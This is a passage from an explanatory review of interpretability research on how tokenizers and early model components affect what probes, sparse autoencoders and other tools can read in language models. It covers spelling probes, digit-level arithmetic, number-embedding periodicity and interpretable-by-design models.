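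In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 each token on its own and recorded which features of a widely used SAE fired. They estimate that 35–45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. To address this, they add a table with one learned vector per token, which the SAE automatically adds to its reconstruction, so the features only have to account for what the context adds. These SAEs reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep concept). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE, though 20 features is a small sample.

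Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a stricter definition and find far lower numbers. They count a feature only if a single complete word accounts for at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations and the strongest is well above the next. They report 1.48% for GPT-2 and 0.14% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. These percentages divide the count from all layers by the number of features in one layer, so the share of all GPT-2 features is about 0.1%.

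The two studies do not really contradict each other, because they use different definitions. A feature that fires for "bug", "bugs" and "insect" could count as rebuilding tokens for Dooms and Wilhelm, but not for Cho and colleagues, whose definition is stricter. Dropping Cho and colleagues' requirement of a complete word raises their count for GPT-2 from 364 features to 4,227. The studies also differ in the layers they cover. Most of the 364 features are in the first layer, where attention has added little context, while Dooms and Wilhelm concentrated on a later layer.

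Single-token features are also more than a by-product of SAE training. When Cho and colleagues deleted them, the model's score for the corresponding token fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across several models and SAEs. The model uses information about the current token, so an SAE should represent it. But these features can crowd out others or be mistaken for something more interesting. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that seemed most closely linked to reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and texts, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens.

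In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on units larger than a token by averaging the vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs the chunk's average. Another predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which should reward information about the topic more than the exact words. They trained both versions and two token-level SAEs on the same billion tokens, using one layer of a Qwen3.5 model.

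In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from the first version represented a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. The difference was larger in a test on backtracking, where a model gives up one approach to a problem and tries another, often using words such as "wait". After the team removed these cue words, the chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the cases, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

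A chunk-level feature can reveal that a passage contains backtracking but not which word marks the change of plan, because a single list of activations covers up to 512 tokens. Researchers would still need a token-level tool to edit a fact at the end of a name.

### Do embeddings contain the spelling?

Some properties, such as spelling, belong to units smaller than a token. If "bug" is a single token, the model receives its number in the vocabulary, not its letters. Many models can still spell. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 correctly spelled 94% of nearly 20,000 tokens when given a few examples.

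A flexible probe could simply memorise the spelling of each token, so three studies tested their probes on tokens or words that the probes had not seen in training:

| Study | Probe | What it predicts | Test items | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiraoka and Inui | non-linear | the letter at a given position | tokens of at least five letters, in 4 models | above 80% for the first letter in three models, then falling with each position |
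| Sato and Sasano | non-linear | whether the token contains a given letter | tokens matched for length | 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 (chance is 50%) |
| Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models* | linear | the first, last or most frequent letter | words of three to nine letters, in 16 models | better than a word-only baseline in every model, with about 70% of the gain already in the embeddings |

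Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings do not fully encode spelling, while Acharya and colleagues say the information about letters is mostly in the embeddings. Both can be right, because Acharya and colleagues measure what share of the signal at the word's own tokens is present before the first layer, and that share can be large even if the signal is far from a complete spelling. They also did not test the third or fourth letter, where Hiraoka and Inui's probes did worse.

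The studies conflict over linear probes, which worked for Acharya and colleagues but failed for Hiraoka and Inui. Differences in the test items may explain this. In a small model of their own, Sato and Sasano found that letters are easier to detect in short tokens (80.4% for up to three letters, 62.3% for seven or more), and Hiraoka and Inui excluded tokens shorter than five letters. The last letter of an English word is also often part of an ending such as "-s" or "-ed", so a probe could partly infer it from the grammar. Running both kinds of probe on the same tokens would show whether these differences explain the conflict.

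Baselines also matter because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Without matching for length, GPT-J's score in Sato and Sasano's test rises from 84.0% to 88.0%. Acharya and colleagues subtract the score a predictor could achieve using simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

Hiraoka and Inui also report that later layers reconstruct the spelling, because probes there predict almost every letter correctly. But those probes read a different vector. To predict the third letter of "token", for instance, they use the one at the position where the model has already written "t" and "o" and is about to write "k". Any model that spells well should therefore show high probe accuracy in its last layers, and the earlier letters make the next one easier to guess.

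Acharya and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing a prompt that asks about a word with one that only mentions it. Asking the question added information at the position of the answer, mainly in the second half of the network and more so in larger models. By their measure, a word's length was not readable at the word itself but became readable where the model was about to answer, so a researcher who probed only the word's own tokens would have missed it.

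A model can learn some spelling from how the tokenizer splits text. Sato and Sasano trained small models on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, which removes all links between letters and meaning. Probes on the embeddings scored 50.0%, no better than chance, when the tokens were whole words, and 58.2% with byte-pair encoding. The merges explain the difference. If a tokenizer always joins b and c early on, a token ending in b will rarely come just before one starting with c within a word, so the model can learn something about letters from which tokens follow each other. In a similar experiment with a tokenizer they designed, the score was 62.4%, and it dropped to 50.1% when they randomly swapped the tokens to destroy these patterns.

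On normal text, models with whole words as tokens still reached 61.2%, so meaning and grammar also provide clues to spelling. How much spelling information a probe can recover depends partly on the tokenizer's merges and partly on regularities in the language that would exist with any tokenizer.

### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

Most of these studies use published models, which differ in size, training text and many other ways besides their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, training data mix and number of training steps. The models differ only in their tokenizers, which range from a byte-level one with 259 entries to several with around 256,000.

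The team also matched the models' starting weights, because differences between the models could otherwise come from random initialization. Two tokenizers may both contain "bug" but give it different entry numbers, so the team combined all the vocabularies into one list and gave each shared token the same initial embedding in every model.

The study could not hold the amount of text fixed. Every model saw about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some tokenizers than in others, so the byte-level model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471. Giving every model the same text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which the team considered worse. They trained four extra models that way as a check, and the differences in robustness did not come from the amount of text. The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once,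 including vocabulary size, method and the text used to build them, so a difference between two models can't be attributed to any one of them.

Altıntaş and colleagues studied the models' behaviour, such as how much accuracy falls when a question contains typing errors. The later papers *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) also study behaviour, comparing the models' scores on standard benchmarks. No published study appears to have applied probes, SAEs or activation patching to the models, although they are publicly available.

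A fair comparison would use the same words in every model and read each word at its last token, because the byte-level model has eleven vectors for "unhappiness" while another model may have one or two. It would also need to find the best layer separately for each model, because a word split into more tokens takes more layers to rebuild. Raw logit lens results would not be comparable, since a correct answer by chance is much more likely with a vocabulary of 259 entries than with one of 256,000.

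Several training runs per tokenizer would also help show how much two models differ when their tokenizers are the same. So far, only the Llama 3.2 tokenizer has three runs in the collection. *Tokenizer Myths* also uses a second collection, TokEval, whose models all train on the same documents in the same order. TokEval includes a series of tokenizers that differ in vocabulary size, so it could help separate the effect of vocabulary size from the effects of other tokenizer differences.

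*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) use controlled tokenizers and probes to study small models that do arithmetic. In both papers, how the tokenizer splits numbers changes what the probes find.

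## Does splitting numbers differently change what a probe finds?

Just before a language model gives the sum of two numbers, a probe at the equals sign can read every digit of the answer in some models but only the first one or two in others. Much of this difference comes from the tokenizer. Gemma 4 splits the 605 in the Space Needle example into three tokens, one per digit. Qwen models also use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

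### One sum, two tokenizers

To solve 347 + 231 = 578, a model with one token per number receives four tokens (347, +, 231 and =) and answers with one, 578. It has to work out all three digits before it produces anything. Training minimises −log p(578), so a near miss does not lower the loss. A model whose top answer is 579 has the same loss as one whose top answer is 112, provided both give 578 the same probability.

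A model with one token per digit receives eight tokens and answers in three steps. Its training loss is

−log p(5) − log p(7 | 5) − log p(8 | 5, 7).

At the equals sign, the model only has to predict the 5. It can leave the 7 and 8 until later, and training gives it separate feedback on each digit.

To get the 5 in 347 + 231 = 578, the model must add 3 and 2 and determine whether the lower digits carry. Here 47 + 31 = 78, so nothing carries. In 347 + 261 = 608, the lower digits add up to 108, so the first digit becomes 6. To get the first digit, the model therefore needs the carry from the lower digits but not the digits themselves.

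### Splitting the input and the output separately

Released models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, by Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, separates them by training small transformers only on three-digit addition. The models have four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and share a vocabulary with one token for each number from 0 to 999. Models that work with digits use only the tokens 0 to 9. This allows the question and the answer to be split differently. For example, a model can be given 347, +, 231 and = and be required to produce 5, 7 and 8. The paper covers 720 models, with ten random seeds and 18 combinations of training settings for each of the four ways of splitting the question and answer.

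They also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The first digit a model produces is then the units digit, which never depends on a carry.

For each way of splitting, the team picked five of the most accurate models and trained linear probes on the vector at the equals sign, with a separate probe for each layer and each digit of the answer.

| Input | Output | Accuracy of the probed models | Digits readable at the last layer |
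|---|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100% | units only |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% | units only |
| digits | whole numbers | 98.9% | all three |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% | all three, the units less clearly |

In the models that produce digits, last-layer probes for the second and third digits scored between 10% and 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. So the output determined which digits the probes could read, however the team split the input. Their explanation, which they call the minimal computation hypothesis, is that a model works out what it needs for the next token, and training puts no direct pressure on it to work out more.

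The model still has access to all the digits of 347 and 231 and goes on to produce the rest of the answer correctly, so the failed probes do not mean that it has lost anything. At the equals sign, it has not yet added the later digits, or at least these probes find almost no usable information about them. The way transformers train does not guarantee the hypothesis. Later positions attend to the equals sign, so the loss on later digits can shape the vectors there too, and a model could prepare those digits in advance, though it does not need to in this task.

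The input does matter in other ways. Among the models that produce whole numbers, those given digits as input were much more accurate (98.9% against 85.3%). Circular probes, which test for the ten digits being arranged around a circle, could read all three digits when the input was digits and the output whole numbers, but they failed in the models that use whole numbers throughout. Linear and non-linear probes still worked in those models, so they seem to store the digits in some other arrangement.

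### When the first digit depends on later ones

The team then repeated the experiment with numbers written in the normal order. The loss at the equals sign still covers only the first digit, but that is now the hundreds digit, so the model has to account for a possible carry from the lower digits before it outputs anything.

Later digits became partly readable in the models that produce digits:

| Input | Second digit, reversed → normal order | Third digit, reversed → normal order |
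|---|---|---|
| digits | 11% → 29% | 10% → 13% |
| whole numbers | 12% → 69% | 18% → 56% |

This is an exception to the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model computes only the token that training currently rewards. Baeumel and her co-authors explain that the model needs the carry to get the first digit right, so it picks up some information about later digits as a by-product. The second digit is easier to read than the third, which makes sense because a carry more often comes from the neighbouring digit.

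The table also shows that the input format has a large effect, which the team doesn't explain. All the probed models solve every test problem, yet probes read the second digit correctly 69% of the time with whole-number input and only 29% with digit input. Perhaps the models that receive digits compute little more than the carry, while the others add the numbers more completely. A probe for the carry would help test this.

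### The same contrast in released models

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) had already found a similar pattern in much larger models. They trained linear probes on the last token of prompts such as "147 + 255 =". In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which split numbers into digits, the probes recovered the first digit of the answer well and the second partly, but their accuracy on the third stayed below 24% at every layer. In Llama-3-8B, which produces the whole answer as one token, the probes recovered all three digits.

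The team concludes that the digit models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry. The models make most of their errors on the first digit in such cases. But Gemma probably makes some use of the units digit. With random digits, the middle digits add up to 9 in 10% of problems, so a model that looked one digit ahead and guessed in those cases would get the first digit right about 95% of the time. Gemma gets it right 97.1% of the time. The paper's estimate for the same rule is 97.4%, but it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely.

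Llama 3 has a similar limit when an answer is too long for one token. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it must produce 223 before 016, but the last digit of 223 depends on a carry that starts two digits to its right. Llama 3's accuracy on that digit drops sharply in such sums, so its lookahead seems to be about one digit, even though its tokens are three digits long.

Probes alone can't show that a model uses the digits they detect. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by changing the model's activations. They identified feed-forward neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, such as the 7 and the 1 in 347 + 231. They then copied those neurons' activations from a second sum, 261 + 512 = 773, into the first. If the units neurons produce only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, such swaps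 changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The groups of neurons often include more than half of a layer.

In Gemma 2 9B, which produces numbers digit by digit, the same search found a hundreds group that covers 70–90% of the neurons in each later layer. It found many tens neurons in only a few layers and no units neurons. This pattern is expected given the model's output, though the team did not test the tens neurons by intervention. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison supports the small controlled experiment but can't replace it.

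The first digit is clearly readable in digit models too, with a suitable probe. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) probed Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign for the digit it was about to produce. Logistic regression, which has a separate direction for each digit, reached about 92% accuracy, as did circular and non-linear probes. Linear regression, which predicts the digit as a position along a single direction, failed at every layer. Both regressions are usually called linear probes, but a single direction cannot order digits that lie on a circle, where 9 is next to 0.

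Sun and colleagues could also read the correct first digit with over 90% accuracy on a problem set that included many the model got wrong, so the model apparently has some information about the right answer that it doesn't fully use. Nearly all of its errors involve the hundreds digit, which fits the difficulty with carries. They repeated the study on Phi-3, which they described as having a different tokenizer, but *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* lists both models as splitting numbers into single digits.

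Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 (about 9%) mention how the models they test split numbers. Another 83 compare models that split numbers differently without saying so, 20 test only one kind of model, and six include a model whose tokenizer is not public. The survey can't show how many of the 83 comparisons would change if they accounted for the tokenizer, and readers of those papers usually have no way to judge.

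### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

A tokenizer with a token for every number up to 999 also gives each number its own embedding. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues studied whether these embeddings encode properties such as a number's last digit. They first looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform. If e(n) is the embedding of n and there are N numbers, the strength of the pattern at frequency ν is ‖F(ν)‖², where

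F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n)·exp(−2πiνn).

A peak at ν = 1/10, called a Fourier spike, means that something in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers.

Every language model and every set of word vectors examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

The team then trained linear probes to predict the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, this is the last digit. They report Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

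κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The main comparison uses models of roughly 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer. At period 10, a transformer reached a κ of 85, or about 87% accuracy. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had an even stronger spike at period 10, but its κ was close to 0.

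### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about this gap. Let Φ_T be the total strength at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T, where T divides N. The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict the remainder better than chance.
2. However large Φ_T is required to be, there are embeddings with at least that much strength for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

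A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because Φ_T/N equals the spread between the average embeddings of the T groups (such as the numbers ending in 0, those ending in 1 and so on), regardless of how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their average.

If Φ_T is zero, all the groups have the same average, as in the XOR encoding of a dot's position. The best logistic regression then gives every group the same probability, but another linear rule can still beat chance, and one reached 75% in the dot example. This doesn't affect the team's results, because their probes use logistic regression.

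For the second part, the proof gives each number the value

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋.

With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, this is the number itself, so the embeddings form a number line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, and each long stretch contains every last digit equally often. With 1,000 numbers, the classifier can therefore identify the last digit at most 10.9% of the time. If B were 0, all numbers with the same last digit would share one value and a classifier could separate the digits perfectly, even though Φ₁₀ would be the same.

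A number line has no visible peak at period 10 because the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong. For an example closer to a real spike, suppose that each number's value is its last digit plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The Fourier transform combines all 1,000 numbers, so the faint pattern adds up to a peak about 27 times as strong as its neighbours. But the noise hides the last digit of any single number, and even the best rule would identify it only about 14% of the time.

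Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard measure of how well a flat boundary can separate groups, takes both kinds of spread into account. For a direction v, it is

(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v),

where S_B describes the spread between the group averages and S_W the spread within the groups. On the number line, the first is 8.25 and the second 83,325, so the groups overlap almost completely. In the LSTM's embeddings, the best direction has a ratio about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer's. Its periodic pattern lies mostly along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also vary a lot.

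### Data, architecture and optimizer

The team kept the Llama 3 tokenizer fixed and changed one other choice at a time. One of these choices was the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models, and Muon is a newer one. The table shows κ at period 10.

| Model and training text | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal text | 85.4 | 72.1 |
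| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network), normal text | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 (another recurrent network), normal text | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM, normal text | – | about 0 |
| Transformer, no number can attend to another | 45.0 | – |
| Transformer, text cut into pairs of tokens | 40.6 | – |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | – |
| Transformer, every number drawn at random | about 0 | – |

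For the swapped version, the team kept the words in place but replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts. The numbers still follow each other naturally, but they no longer fit the words around them. The transformer's score fell by more than 56 points. It fell by about 40 when numbers were prevented from attending to each other, so the model learns from both the surrounding words and other numbers. In the last version, the team drew each number at random according to how common it is. The spikes remained, but the probes did no better than chance.

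The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with the transformer's 72.1. The two newer recurrent networks do well, so reading text in sequence doesn't seem to cause the LSTM's failure. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's κ to 39. The choice of optimizer matters less, and Muon was better for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet while AdamW was better for Mamba-2.

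### Why addition over several tokens forces the structure

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone to rule out ordinary text as the source of the pattern. κ was nearly perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 under both optimizers when numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens. When numbers had up to three digits and were each a single token, κ stayed near chance, and the spikes changed with the optimizer and the random seed.

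To see why, consider 250,700 + 310,600 = 561,300. The last tokens of the two numbers are 700 and 600, which add up to 1,300. The model has to produce 300 and carry 1. In general, each output token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000.

So the model has to produce 300 for both 700 + 600 and 100 + 200, treating numbers as if they wrapped around after 999. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, wrapping around doesn't change a number's last digit or whether it is even, and patterns with those periods are useful for the task. These models use the same matrix for reading and producing tokens, so learning to produce the right token directly changes the embeddings.

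In the single-token task, no sum exceeds 999, so nothing wraps around. The model could place the numbers along a line, memorise the answers or do something else. This fits the failure of circular probes in Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann's small models that use whole numbers throughout. It also suggests that wrap-around matters more than the number of tokens. Earlier transformers that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around, did arrange the numbers in a circle.

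Wrap-around can't be the whole explanation. When the team wrote the numbers in other bases, base 15 produced clear structure at periods 3, 5 and 15, but base 16 produced none, although its digits wrap around too. They point out that addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime. Base 9, also a power of a single prime, would be a useful further test.

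### Is the single-token dataset too small?

The two tasks also differ in how often sums repeat during training. The single-token task has only about 500,000 different sums, so the models saw each one roughly a thousand times and could memorise the answers. When adding nine-digit numbers, a model hardly ever sees the same sum twice. With AdamW, one of the two single-token runs suddenly learned to solve new sums after a long period of memorising, and the other never did. The lack of structure might therefore come from repetition instead of the tokenizer.

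A further experiment makes this less likely. The team trained models on six-digit addition, which has far too many possible sums for a model to see them all. They used two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into three-digit tokens and one that gives most numbers a single token. Only the three-digit tokenizer produced the spikes and the readable groups, so the failure does not require a small dataset.

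But the control introduces a new difference, because the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand. Each token appears far less often in training, which leaves much less data for learning its embedding, so the model might need more training. A cleaner test would keep the three-digit tokens and limit the six-digit task to 500,000 different sums. If the structure still appeared, repeating the same sums could not explain its absence in the single-token task.

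### How much belongs to the tokenizer?

The tokenizer has a decisive effect on what a probe can read of an answer's digits at the equals sign, mainly through how it splits the output. Experiments on small transformers show this under controlled conditions, and results from released models are consistent with it. The order of the digits and the form of the input still affected the details, changing how much the probes could read of later digits.

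Whether splitting numbers differently changes the structure a probe finds in number embeddings depends on what the model trains on. In models that learn only addition, changing the tokenizer can move κ from near chance to nearly perfect. In models trained on ordinary text, changing the data or the architecture can move κ almost as much with the same tokenizer. Changing the optimizer moved κ by at most 13 points.

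Results from released models confirm that text can provide what single-token addition doesn't. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and κ was above 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10 in all eight. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the embeddings in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families share the same 63 strongest frequencies. But every model in these two comparisons has tokens for multi-digit numbers. A model with only ten digit tokens has too few number embeddings for the same test, so the agreement may not extend to Gemma or Qwen.

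The choice of probe can also have a large effect when the tokenizer stays the same. Štefánik and colleagues built a probe from sine waves and applied it to the last token of long numbers in a small Llama model. The probe identified the preceding number token with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, reached about 50% and identified no tokens more than two positions back.

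Some effects that seem to come from the tokenizer have other causes. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines how models' internal vectors change between 9 and 10. The change is similar in Llama 3, which has a single token for 10, and in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, which split it into two.

Nobody has yet varied the tokenizer together with the data, architecture and optimizer on ordinary text, so we can't say what percentage of the effect comes from each. But researchers can compare models more fairly by probing each one at the position where it is about to produce the digit in question. A probe for the tens digit at the equals sign, for example, tests Llama 3 when it has to produce that digit, but tests Gemma one step too early.

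## Can early components be built so that later tools see more?

Developers mostly choose tokenizers and encoders for accuracy and cost, and the effect on what later tools can read is incidental. Some researchers think models have to be trained to have readable structure. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools are used to explain models that weren't trained to make those explanations valid. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and an SAE feature can help reconstruct a vector without corresponding to anything the model uses in its computation.

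Others think ordinary training already produces separable parts, which the tools only have to find. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a network does not seem to use all its weights on every input.

Attempts to build in readable structure can fail in ways that are easy to miss. A developer can add a readable layer that the model hardly relies on, or let the same information reach the output by another route. Either way, a tool would clearly show a layer that has little effect on the output.

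### A sparse image encoder

CLIP ends in a projection that turns each image or caption into a vector. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version whose vectors have 768 numbers, makes them 72 times as wide, with 55,296 numbers, and sets every negative number to zero. It keeps CLIP's usual training on matching and mismatched pairs of images and captions.

These changes make the vectors sparse. With negative numbers, two vectors can be active in the same places and still be unrelated by the usual measure, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are, because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Without negative numbers, two vectors are fully unrelated only if they are active in different places, so training on mismatched pairs favours vectors with few active entries. In small trials, Qin and colleagues got lower accuracy when they forced sparsity directly, by keeping only the 512 largest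 entries or by penalising activity, and when they removed the negative numbers without widening the vector.

They then trained two full-size models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with different settings for how sparse the vectors become:

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Classification, average of six tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
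| Fine-grained classification, average of six tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Making the vectors sparser barely reduces classification accuracy but makes search worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas the captions in the search test usually describe several things. If so, the main subject has become easier to read but everything around it has become harder to read, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to study a whole scene. The wider projection also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so Qin and colleagues can't say whether the good classification scores come from the sparsity or the extra parameters.

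The clearest gain is that features are easier to name. Most respond to both images and text. The "dog" feature, for example, fires for photographs of dogs, for logos and for the printed word. A researcher can therefore name a feature by running a list of 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which activate it most. With an ordinary SAE, a person or another model has to name the features.

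The evidence that the features are also more coherent is weaker. Qin and colleagues measured how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. The sparser model scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two published SAEs and a baseline of 0.485. But one of those SAEs was built for a smaller CLIP encoder, and the similarity scores come from CLIP. Results from the click test that Colin and colleagues ran with people would be more convincing.

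Qin and colleagues connected the sparser encoder to Llama 3.1 8B to test whether a later system uses the encoder's features. The model answered image questions about as well as it did with the ordinary encoder. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they set the features most closely tied to the correct label to zero and increased those tied to another label chosen at random. The model's answers shifted from the correct label towards the other one, so it relies on these features.

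Information can still get around an edit, though. Suppressing a concept had a larger effect when more features were removed, so one concept evidently occupies several features, and deleting the most obvious one leaves the rest. Strongly amplifying many features made the model produce abnormally long, broken answers. The test questions also covered only the main subject, so the results don't show whether someone could change one object without affecting its neighbours. Only the encoder's last layer is sparse, so a vision-language model that takes its vectors from an earlier layer, as many do, would gain nothing.

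### Embeddings that contain the spelling

An ordinary token embedding has to pick up a token's spelling indirectly from text. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, supply it directly. They give each of the 256 possible bytes its own learned vector b and compute the embedding of a token t as

e(t) = ½ · [e_tok(t) + (1/α) · Σ Rᵢbᵢ].

Here e_tok is the ordinary embedding, and the sum runs over the token's first 16 bytes. Rᵢ rotates each byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position, so "bat" and "tab" get different sums, and α keeps the two halves about the same size.

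The new embeddings have almost no drawbacks and even save compute. Models with 44 to 816 million parameters reached the same test loss with about 8% less training when they used them. The advantage did not shrink when Rabe and colleagues trained a 106-million-parameter model on ten times as much data.

A probe on these embeddings should find letters easily, because the letters are built into them. Rabe and colleagues tested how well the model can use them. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter in a word, and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither version could spell any word backwards. A researcher who relied on the probe would greatly overestimate how well this model can spell.

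Most of the improvement in text prediction doesn't depend on letter order either. The test loss was 2.912 with ordinary embeddings, 2.897 with the new ones and 2.899 without the rotation. Learning which letters a token contains helps the model meet its training objective, but learning where they are apparently adds little.

The model does not have to use the letters, because the ordinary embedding is still part of the sum and identifies the token by itself. The change affects only the input, so the logit lens is still limited to the same vocabulary.

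### A language model that answers through concepts

The company Guide Labs built readable structure into a much larger model, Steerling-8B. Between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix, it inserted a module that splits the final vector h into three parts. The first, k, combines named concepts from a list of over 33,000. The second, u, combines concepts that the model learned without labels, and r is whatever remains. The score for a token with row w in the unembedding matrix is then

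h·w = k·w + u·w + r·w,

and k·w is itself a sum with one term for each named concept. The split is exact, unlike the one that He and colleagues obtained by training an SAE on a finished model's unembedding matrix.

The named concepts need labelled text. Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the final list of concepts, and trained a separate model to label more than a trillion tokens. The module accounts for only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, but that figure doesn't include the labelling work.

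The model uses the concepts, since their contributions are part of the score, and turning one up or down changes the output by a known amount. But the model can also bypass them through u and r. If it put nearly everything into r, the equation would still be exact, but the named concepts would explain almost nothing. Guide Labs recognises this problem, and one of its five conditions for a valid explanation is that the named parts carry enough of the prediction. It reports that larger models send more of the prediction through concepts and less through the remainder.

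A concept can also carry more information than its label suggests. If the activation of "football" rises slightly in texts from a certain newspaper, the model can use that to predict the newspaper's style, and the explanation will mention football. Because the module comes after all the transformer layers, it can show that "football" raised a word's score, but not how those layers computed its activation.

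Guide Labs trained models with and without the module across three orders of magnitude of compute. It reports that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed with scale, and that its measures of interpretability improve as the models get larger. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison with and without the module is much better evidence of the module's effect than this gap, because Steerling-8B also differs from those open models in its training objective.

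All these results come from the developer. The measures of interpretability include how accurately the model predicts the concepts, which training directly rewards, so improvement there is expected. An outside test of whether people could use the concepts to find a fault planted in the model would be stronger evidence.

A researcher can test which words in a prompt affected a model's answer by hiding each word in turn and measuring the change. Steerling-8B's pretraining objective makes this test more reliable. In an ordinary language model, a prompt with a hidden word is unlike anything from training, so the answer may change simply because the input is strange. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one, so prompts with hidden words resemble its training data.

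### Weights that are mostly zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went furthest in building structure into the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had a few connections, whereas in an ordinary transformer every neuron can read from every entry of the residual stream.

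They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that can still perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

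They also did the reverse and froze only the circuit. Performance fell severely. This is the most direct test in any of these projects of whether information bypasses the readable part, because a model with a second route would have kept working.

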